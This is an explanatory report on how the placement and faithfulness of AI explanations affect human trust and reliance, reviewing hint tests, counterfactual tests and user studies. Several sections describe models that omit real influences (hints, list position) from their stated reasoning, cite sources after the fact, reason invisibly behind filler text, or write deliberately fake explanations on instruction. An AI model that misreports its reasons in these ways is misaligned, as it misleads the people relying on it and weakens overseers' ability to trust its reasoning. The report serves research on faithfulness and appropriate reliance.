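# How the position and faithfulness of AI explanations affect whether people rely on AI answers

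## Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

AI assistants usually give reasons with their answers. In this report, an explanation is any text a model generates to give reasons for its answer. Its position (before or after the answer) and its faithfulness (whether it reflects what led the model to the answer) could both affect how much people rely on the answer. These two properties are easy to confuse, because reasons that come before an answer look like the reasoning that produced it.

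This matters most when a reader cannot easily check the answer and has little to go on except the reasons given for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately recreated this situation by asking high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem themselves. Comparing kinds of explanation on people who can solve the problem reveals little, because they don't need the explanation.

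Users see three main forms of explanation. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, written for users. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display this summary instead of the raw trace. An answer-first justification, also called a post-hoc justification, is a set of reasons the model generates after giving its answer.

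### The hotel at the top of the list

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the two because many researchers were measuring one and reporting the other. A third property, correctness, is whether the facts and inferences in the explanation are right.

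Suppose a traveller pastes a list of five hotels into an assistant and asks which to book. The assistant recommends the first hotel because it is at the top of the list, and its recommendation changes if the list is shuffled. But the reason it gives is that guests praise the hotel in their reviews. The traveller checks the reviews and finds them as good as the assistant said. The explanation is plausible and its facts are correct, but it is unfaithful because the reviews played no part in the choice. Reading the reviews can't reveal this. Reordering the list and asking again might, which is roughly how researchers test models, but few travellers would think of it.

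Now suppose the assistant replies, "I recommend this hotel because it was first on your list." This explanation is faithful, but it sounds bad. Most people would think less of this assistant than of the other one, although both choose hotels in exactly the same way. The hotel was first on the list, but that is not a good reason to book it. An accurate account of bad reasoning will usually include the bad reasoning, so an explanation can be faithful without being correct.

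Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, tested a case like this example. They gave twelve models sets of five fictional hotels and asked for one recommendation with a short reason, randomising each hotel's rating, price, other features and place in the list. Ratings and prices had the largest effects. The top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points over the lowest. Hotels in later slots were 2 to 4 points less likely to be chosen than the first. If position had no effect, each slot would win 20% of the time, so the average bias lifts the first slot to about 22%. For one model, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage was about 26 points, which would put the first slot near 41%. Yet the models mentioned position in at most 0.7% of their stated reasons.

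Many of the reasons that omit list position are still accurate. When position changes only a few choices in a hundred, it usually isn't why the model chose a hotel. Baig and colleagues found that stated reasons broadly matched the real influences (rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). Gemini 2.0 Flash's omissions are harder to justify, because position must have decided a fair share of its choices. Stated reasons also overstated some influences. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for about 2% of the measured influence across the models. Choosing by list order alone is probably most typical of weaker models. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of 28 models on 3,600 choices among New York hotels, found that the more capable models followed price and quality, while weaker ones favored one position or showed almost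 no preference.

### Right for the wrong reason

Citations raise the same problem, though they look easier to check. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. When asked for the capital of Germany, such a system may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look through the documents for one that agrees. The citation is correct because the page states that Berlin is the capital, but the system did not get its answer from the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and point out that the output is identical to that of a system that did use the page.

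In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a small open model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved to the text containing the pasted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on other web pages.

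A reader cannot see any of this from a single explanation. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, reproduce an exchange with an early version of GPT-4. The model translated "doctor" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and explained that masculine is the default. Asked which professions default to the feminine, it included "teacher". In a fresh session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and again gave the masculine default as its reason. Each explanation sounds plausible alone, but the second contradicts what the model said about "teacher" in the first session.

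Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's judgements of an explanation can measure its plausibility but not its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge acts on reasoning the model never used. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so none will match the model's reasoning exactly, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

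### When a faithful explanation helps

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. A faithful explanation may be most useful to a reader when the answer is wrong. In the hotel case, the answer counts as right if the top hotel happens to suit the traveller best, and wrong if a better one was further down the list.

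| | Faithful explanation: "it was first on your list" | Unfaithful explanation: "guests praise it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The reason looks worthless, and the traveller may turn down a good hotel. | The traveller books a good hotel and wrongly concludes that the assistant weighs reviews. |
| **Wrong answer** | The reason looks worthless, so the traveller compares the other hotels and can catch the error. | The reviews check out, nothing prompts a second look, and the traveller books the worse hotel. |

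The top row shows a drawback of faithful explanations. An assistant that always chooses by list order gives the same poor reason whether its answer is right or wrong, so the traveller learns to doubt every answer. That doubt is fair, but it doesn't help the traveller tell which answers are wrong. Faithful explanations are more useful when the model's reasoning is sound in some cases but not others, and unsound reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. Readers can then use the reasons to judge which answers to rely on.

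The reader must also be able to recognise a bad reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, while a doctor sees the flaw. Unlike faithfulness, plausibility therefore depends on the reader. A faithful account of a subtle mistake may be no help to someone outside the field.

A helpful explanation does not have to be faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's decision. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because the explanations look worse when the answer is wrong, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model decided. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions therefore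 shows that the explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

### Four meanings of placement

Placement is where or when the explanation appears relative to the answer or to the reader's own decision. Experiments on placement vary four different things, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

In its most literal sense, an explanation's position is where it appears in the text relative to the answer. An explanation-first response gives its reasons before the answer, and an answer-first response gives them after. Language models generate text in sequence, with each piece depending on what came before, so the written reasons can influence the answer only if they come first. However, a model may already be heading for a particular answer before it writes any reasoning, and a justification written afterwards may still name the real cause. Baig and colleagues normally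 had the models name a hotel and then give the reason. When they reversed the order for a subset of the choices, no feature's estimated influence changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. Display order can also differ from the order of generation, as when an interface puts the answer at the top and the reasoning in a collapsed section below it.

In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people looked at photographs of meals and, with help from a simulated AI, chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. For one group, the AI's suggestion appeared after a 30-second delay.

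Display on request leaves the choice to the reader. Another group in the same experiment saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

One aspect of timing is whether people make their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. Another group chose an ingredient unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. People who have already decided can compare their view with the AI's, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reasons.

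In all of these designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared together. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tested the timing of the advice as a whole, and their results cannot isolate the effect of the explanation's timing. In a fact-checking task, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed participants the rationale instantly, after a delay, or on demand.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system or an answer, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the person does, usually whether they accept the answer. The two often rise and fall together, but not always, so a trust rating is weak evidence about what people will do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that people may place high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on one they do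 not much trust. For example, a traveller who doesn't much trust chatbots may still book the room one suggests if they have only five minutes to find somewhere to stay. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it.

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. Researchers have studied underreliance less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. The traveller who rejects the best hotel because the explanation was "it was first on your list" has underrelied, even if the reaction is sensible.

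More trust is therefore not good in itself. A fluent justification that makes people more willing to accept every answer will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Whether they end up better off depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Liao and Vaughan describe the aim as an appropriate level of trust, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves. The equivalent for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person who lacks this ability can still score well by accepting every answer from a very accurate system.

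People can even give better ratings to designs that protect them less from an AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the 199 participants gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They trusted and liked those designs less and found them harder to use. A developer who chose among the interfaces by user satisfaction would therefore have passed over the most protective ones.

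## What tests of models show about answer order and faithfulness

In experiments on models, without human readers, reasons given before an answer have not reliably been more faithful than justifications written afterwards, though readers may expect them to be. Models often omit from their reasoning something that changed their answer. In a 2026 comparison of the two orders, explanations written after the answer scored as more faithful.

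### Two orders of generation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Between memory losses, you can read the board and add one word, but you then forget anything you worked out and didn't write down.

In explain-then-predict, the model writes an explanation based on the question, then writes an answer based on both the question and the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the model writes an answer based on the question alone, then writes an explanation based on both the question and the answer. In this second order, the answer cannot depend on the explanation, because the explanation hasn't been written yet.

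Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, is explain-then-predict. Reasoning traces are too. A response can contain explanations in both orders if the model generates a long trace, then an answer, then a short justification of that answer.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written explanation. Only explain-then-predict, in which the explanation comes before the answer, can meet this requirement. But if an assistant picks a hotel because it was first on the user's list, and then writes that as its reason, the explanation still has explanatory faithfulness.

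A model can explain an answer accurately after giving it, even though it keeps no memory beyond the text, because the question is still in that text and the model can process again whatever pushed it towards the answer. This doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model generates its explanations by the same process as its answers, with no extra information about how it reached those answers.

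### Reasons that come first may not matter

A model that writes its explanation first may already have settled on an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On some tasks, the probe detected the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found changed the answer far more than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions, so the probe had found something that helped determine the answer.

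Written reasoning can also influence an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and then calculates 42 from these numbers by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1). But nobody could learn this rule just from being told that the list explains the 42. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still reach 42, and a person who read the list literally would misunderstand it.

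### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Interfering with a model's reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and chose that option.

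In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer every time. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning, the answer did not depend on it. In a related test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one case, the reasoning clearly affected the answer. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

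The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, probably because the model could do the science without it. With no reasoning, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. If that is because larger models can answer more questions directly, written reasoning will tend to affect their answers less on any given task as models improve.

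The same researchers tested whether models did useful reasoning that did not appear in the text. They replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found a different result in newer models. Meaningless filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another, and many other frontier models also improved. These models can therefore do part of their reasoning without writing it down, while producing unrelated text.

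In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) identified a weakness in editing tests. Worked solutions in popular maths benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia put errors into the last third of such solutions and gave them to a small open model, whose accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When only the answer line was deleted, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so a researcher could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the last steps of reasoning were vital.

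Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 1%. The problem may therefore be small for large models. When the models wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results, since small models probably need the intermediate steps to solve maths problems.

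### Adding a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation mentions a hint that changed its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the explanation mentions the hint.

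*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces hint-based tests of faithfulness to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who swayed models with suggested answers and patterns in the example questions. The models never mentioned these influences in their step-by-step reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models that generate long reasoning traces. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In both studies, the models reasoned before answering, but their reasoning usually left out something that had influenced the answer.

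Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and got higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7%. These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier score, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging more generous. A second judging method raised the overall average for the same responses to 82.6%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models mentioned an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79% of cases, but a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 36%.

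What users learn about the hint also depends on which part of the output they read. Young searched the reasoning traces and the final responses for keywords about the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces and about 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword matching is crude, and a short response has less room for detail, but the gap is very large. Someone who reads only the final response, or a summary that omits the hint, would usually not learn about it.

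Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that all explanations are selective, so one that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, and what it does include can still be faithful. They tested three small models that failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. When they took the responses that didn't mention the hint and replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

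They also generated many responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata, generating more responses barely raised the chance of a mention for any model.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis found that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then lead it to choose C. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) raises the possibility that the model instead commits to the hinted option as soon as it has processed the prompt, then generates a justification. The difference matters less to a reader than to researchers, because the reader sees one response, and in both cases it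 contains arguments with no sign that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

### Changing the question

Hint tests and editing tests mostly examine reasoning that comes before the answer. To compare the two orders, researchers need a test that works equally well on a justification given after the answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced such a test, the counterfactual test, which changes something in the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the change.

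Siegel and colleagues give an example in which a model must say whether a sentence follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither. In the text, four horses pull a carriage carrying three people, and the sentence says that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. When the researchers changed the text to "four joyous horses", the model's answer shifted sharply, and it explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This explanation counts as faithful because it mentions the word that changed the answer. But a joyous horse can be thin, so this is another faithful explanation that isn't correct.

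In the 2023 experiments, for up to 59% of questions, the researchers found a word that changed the model's answer when inserted but was missing from its explanation. But a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They defined a word's influence as the total shift in the model's answer probabilities, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the word is inserted. If 70 percentage points move from "neither" to "contradicts", the influence is 0.7. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. It is 0 if there is no relationship, and higher if explanations tend to mention the more influential words.

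Siegel and colleagues tried both orders with three sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of questions. Predict-then-explain scored higher in five of the nine comparisons, and explain-then-predict scored higher in the other four.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapted the test to models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used image-editing software to remove one object, such as a backpack, then checked how much the answer probabilities changed and whether the explanations mentioned the object. They tested eight open models on two sets of questions, and predict-then-explain scored higher in all 16 comparisons. The averages across the eight models appear in the table, under the results for the largest Llama 2 model.

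| Task | Explain-then-predict | Predict-then-explain |
|---|---|---|
| Text: does a sentence follow from a passage? (Llama 2 70B) | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| Text: common-sense multiple choice (Llama 2 70B) | 0.038 | 0.083 |
| Text: which sentence defies common sense? (Llama 2 70B) | 0.238 | 0.172 |
| Photographs: multiple-choice questions (eight models) | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| Photographs: does a sentence fit the picture? (eight models) | 0.129 | 0.264 |

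The justifications scored higher than the step-by-step reasoning, but both were poor guides to what had affected the answer. A correlation of 0.3 means that an object's influence accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether the explanation mentions it.

Differences between the answers that the two orders produce explain little of the advantage. When the researchers kept only the cases in which both orders gave the same answer to the original photograph, the average gap shrank only from 0.119 to 0.110. Part of the gap may come from how much the explanations include. A model that reasons step by step about a picture may list many objects, whether or not they matter, and this lowers the correlation. Siegel and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the common-sense multiple-choice questions, where wordy explanations repeated much of the question and scored close to zero.

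Both comparisons used open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, and the photograph study switched off the models' built-in reasoning where possible. Comparing a long reasoning trace from a current frontier model with the justification that follows it might give different results.

### The order can change the answer

Changing the order of the answer and the reasoning can also change what the model answers. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) asked four models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first. The two answers agreed 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, but in some cases the order visibly affected the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When it answered first,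 it said no and then explained that prizes go to people, not countries. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Wole Soyinka's 1986 prize for literature and answered yes.

Reasoning before answering does not always improve accuracy. On a question about when to watch out for vampires, the answer-first response was, correctly, that vampires aren't real, while the explanation-first response was based on vampire folklore and was wrong.

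*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a more recent and more extreme case. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a short prompt telling it to work through the situation and the task first, the model was right every time. With the same instructions inside a long prompt that also encouraged it to lead with its conclusion, it was right in 0% of trials for one version and 30% for another. One response began with "Walk" and then correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop was due to order.

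The order in which a model answers and explains can affect its accuracy, which is a problem for studies of readers. Llama 2 70B got 85.5% of the passage questions right when it answered first and 74.9% when it explained first. If researchers generate a fresh response in each order and show them to two groups, one group may see more wrong answers than the other. A difference in reliance could then come from the quality of the answers rather than the position of the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by showing both groups the same response, with its parts swapped for one group. That isolates the effect of display order, but one group then reads the parts in a different order from the one in which the model generated them.

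### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. One reason is that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. In a test where a professor's hint points to C, the model might have switched to C even without the hint.

Young's results give a rough idea of how often models change their answers for reasons unrelated to a hint. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. One "hint" only reordered the options so that the chosen wrong answer came first, and models switched to that answer in about 3% of runs. They switched in 34% of runs when given the professor's opinion, so unrelated changes can explain few of those switches. When told that they had given the answer before, they switched in only 11% of runs. Unrelated changes could account for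 more than a quarter of those switches, which may help explain why models mentioned this hint least.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output, so an inserted word may change an answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The photograph study included a control for this kind of effect, in which 500 pictures went through the editing software without having anything removed. With predict-then-explain, one model's answer still changed in 3.6% of cases, compared with 9.4% when an object was removed. With explain-then-predict, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%.

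Removing the object clearly changed some answers, but more than a third of the changes in one order, and more than half in the other, might have happened anyway. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the object may not have omitted anything important. Answers were less stable with explain-then-predict, so this noise probably lowered its score more, and the true gap between the orders may be smaller than the measured one.

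The last objection is that edited inputs can be unnatural. People rarely write about joyous horses, for example, and a model may react to the odd text or ignore it and answer from what it learned in training. Siegel and colleagues had another model screen the edits and kept only the most sensible fifth. In the photograph study, human judges found that the task still made sense in 86% of the edited cases they checked. The objection applies less to the professor hint, since users often tell an assistant what they or someone else believes the answer to be.

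*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that nobody knows a model's actual reasoning, so researchers have nothing to check a faithfulness test against. They have to infer faithfulness from the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

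These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages, and on any verdict about a single explanation, than on the general finding that models omit real influences. Drift is far too rare to account for the professor's effect, and models still failed to mention the professor in 46% of those switches. Passing a test shows only that the explanation mentioned the one thing the researchers had changed, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the idea that reasons are faithful because they come before the answer. The evidence that justifications are generally more faithful is weaker, since it comes mainly from open models answering questions about photographs.

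## Studies in which people rate and rank AI responses

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, varied whether the answer came before or after the explanation, and whether they told the model to explain itself sincerely. When people compared responses side by side, they ranked deliberately fake explanations below sincere ones, and in one of two comparisons they preferred the answer to come before the explanation. When they rated the same responses one at a time, they trusted all the kinds about equally.

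### The headline experiment

The 99 participants imagined they were star reporters choosing headlines with the help of several assistants. They read snippets, each usually the first sentence or two of an article. In one, a divorced woman admits to drunk texting and a little stalking, and assures other new ex-wives that they will survive. The researchers used 16 snippets and left out politics and other topics that might affect trust. They generated the responses with GPT-3.5 because more people had used it than GPT-4, which was behind a paywall.

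Participants saw 11 responses to the same snippet, one at a time. For each response, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that it made sense, that it helped them decide on a headline, and that they trusted the assistant. They then ranked some of the responses by trustworthiness, in three small groups. They repeated the procedure with a second snippet, giving 66 ratings and six rankings per person. The responses appeared in random order throughout.

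For explanation-first responses, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "first provide an explanation for how you chose to generate the headline" and then give the headline. For answer-first responses, they reversed the order. For fake responses, they asked for the headline and then "a completely fake explanation", which had to differ from the logic the model had actually followed. For cross-domain responses, the model first guessed five headlines that the same writer might produce on subjects such as art or science, then used those guesses to write its own headline. Each response appeared all at once, so the experiment varied the order of the text but not when the explanation arrived, as other experiments do.

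Two styles contained no explanation. One was the headline alone. In the other, the researchers put a boast before the headline that began, "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities", and called the headline the most appropriate one.

The explanation-first, answer-first, fake and cross-domain styles each had a second version written with "history", which brought the total to ten styles. For these versions, the model also had to take into account five of the writer's earlier articles and their headlines, chosen for their similarity to the new article. The fake version instead used unrelated articles, and the researchers asked for a fake explanation that referred to them. The paper's main table lists an eleventh style as a bare headline written with history, but its appendix describes it as the original journalist's own headline. The rankings included neither, so the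 discrepancy doesn't affect them.

### What the ratings and rankings found

Whatever the style of the response, most participants somewhat or strongly agreed that it made sense, that it was useful and that they trusted the assistant. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5. Style made no detectable difference to ratings of whether the response made sense (p = 0.86), usefulness (p = 0.92) or trust (p = 0.60). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the styles had the same effect.

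Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust all responses equally, including deceptive ones, when they see each response on its own. This is a little too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Each style received about 198 trust ratings. If these typically varied by about a point, the study would probably have detected a style that differed from the rest by a third of a point, but it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point.

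The rankings separated most of the styles:

| Group | Styles ranked | Pairs with no clear difference | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | Boast, explanation-first, answer-first, fake | Explanation-first and answer-first (p = 0.53) | p ≤ 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With history | Explanation-first, answer-first, fake | None | p ≤ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mixed | Explanation-first and cross-domain, each with and without history | Explanation-first and cross-domain, both with history (p = 0.083) and without (p = 0.062) | p ≤ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

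Sincere explanations ranked above fake ones both with and without history. Even the fake explanations ranked above the boast. In the mixed group, responses written with history did better than those written without it.

Sharma and colleagues found a preference for answer-first explanations in only one comparison, the one with history. Without history, answer-first and explanation-first responses were statistically indistinguishable, and the mixed group contained no answer-first responses. The paper's discussion overstates this evidence by saying that answer-first explanations outranked the other types both with and without history.

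Order may matter more with history because an explanation-first response has to discuss several old articles before it gets to the headline. Some participants said they trusted a response more when the answer came before the justification, and some praised concise responses. But nobody tested this explanation, and the difference between the two groups could have other causes.

The tiny p-values are also less conclusive than they look. The rankings came from 99 people but covered responses to only 16 snippets. If a few of the explanation-first responses were clumsy, that would have lowered dozens of rankings. The statistical test also treats each person's ranks as independent, although ranking one response first means no other response can be first. People probably did prefer the answer-first versions of these responses, but it is much less certain that they would prefer answer-first responses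 in general.

### A better order or a better headline

Sharma and colleagues had the model write a new response for each style rather than swap parts of a single response, so participants may have been ranking the headlines as well as the explanations.

The headlines differed between answer-first and explanation-first responses, since their average ROUGE-1 scores differed. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a headline shares with the one the journalist wrote. With history, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.143 for answer-first responses and 0.138 for explanation-first ones. Without history, the averages were 0.136 and 0.128. These gaps are within the margin of error, and ROUGE-1 is a crude measure, since a good headline may share no words with the original.

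Average headline quality, at least as ROUGE-1 measures it, doesn't explain the preference for answer-first. Sharma and colleagues note that the scores and the trust rankings follow a similar pattern, but the gap in scores between answer-first and explanation-first was slightly larger without history, where people had no preference between the two. However, the scores are averages over as many as 1,500 snippets, and the headlines for the 16 snippets in the survey could have differed more.

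The same problem affects the finding that people preferred responses written with history. Sharma and colleagues suggest that explanations seem more comprehensive when they refer to earlier articles. But the model had also seen five of the writer's headlines and could imitate them, which brought its headlines closer to the journalist's (0.138 against 0.128 for explanation-first responses). A reporter might well trust an assistant more because it wrote a better headline.

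### Boasts and deliberate lies

Sharma and colleagues also conclude that adding an explanation increases trust. In the rankings, however, the response without an explanation was the boast, and some participants gave its claim of long, deep thought as a reason for distrust. None of the ranked groups included the bare headline, which would have been a better comparison. The rankings therefore show that people prefer an explanation to a boast, but not whether they prefer it to a plain answer. In their comments, some participants said that the lack of an explanation made a response less trustworthy, while others said it made a response more trustworthy.

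Length could also have helped the explanations, which were presumably longer than the boast. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an analysis of how people rate AI responses, length had a stronger association with ratings than any other feature. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. But in *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no noticeable difference in length between the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected.

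The experiment varied the instruction to the model, and the "fake" explanations are the ones it gave when told to lie about its reasons. The researchers didn't check whether these were really unfaithful or whether the sincere explanations were faithful, and they acknowledge the second gap as a key limitation. Some "fake" explanations may have been partly accurate, because a model that can't reliably report why it chose a headline can't reliably avoid the true reason either.

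Participants could not see how the model had chosen its headline, so they must have ranked the fake explanations lower because of something in the text. In the responses with history, they could have noticed an obviously irrelevant source, such as an old article about gardening cited as the basis for the divorce headline. Participants did say that irrelevant information reduced their trust. The fairer comparison is between the answer-first and fake responses without history, because both put the headline first and neither drew on old articles. The sincere explanations still ranked higher, so the instruction to lie probably made the explanations themselves less convincing.

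Ordinary unfaithful explanations may contain no such clue. If an assistant picks a hotel because of its position in the list but cites its good reviews, the stated reason sounds good. The main experiment doesn't show that people would trust that assistant less. Other experiments use false explanations designed to be persuasive, which is a harder test for readers.

Finally, the study measured self-reported trust. Participants never had to publish a headline, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. Sharma and colleagues point out that their set-up lacked the uncertainty that is part of a standard definition of trust. Headlines also have no single right answer, so the study cannot measure overreliance. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably write better headlines and more convincing false explanations for them.

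### Why comparison changes the judgement

People often judge the same things differently when they see them together than when they see each one alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the new-looking dictionary offered more.

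Features that are hard to judge alone have more influence when people can compare options. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with twice as many. Hsee and colleagues call this difference evaluability.

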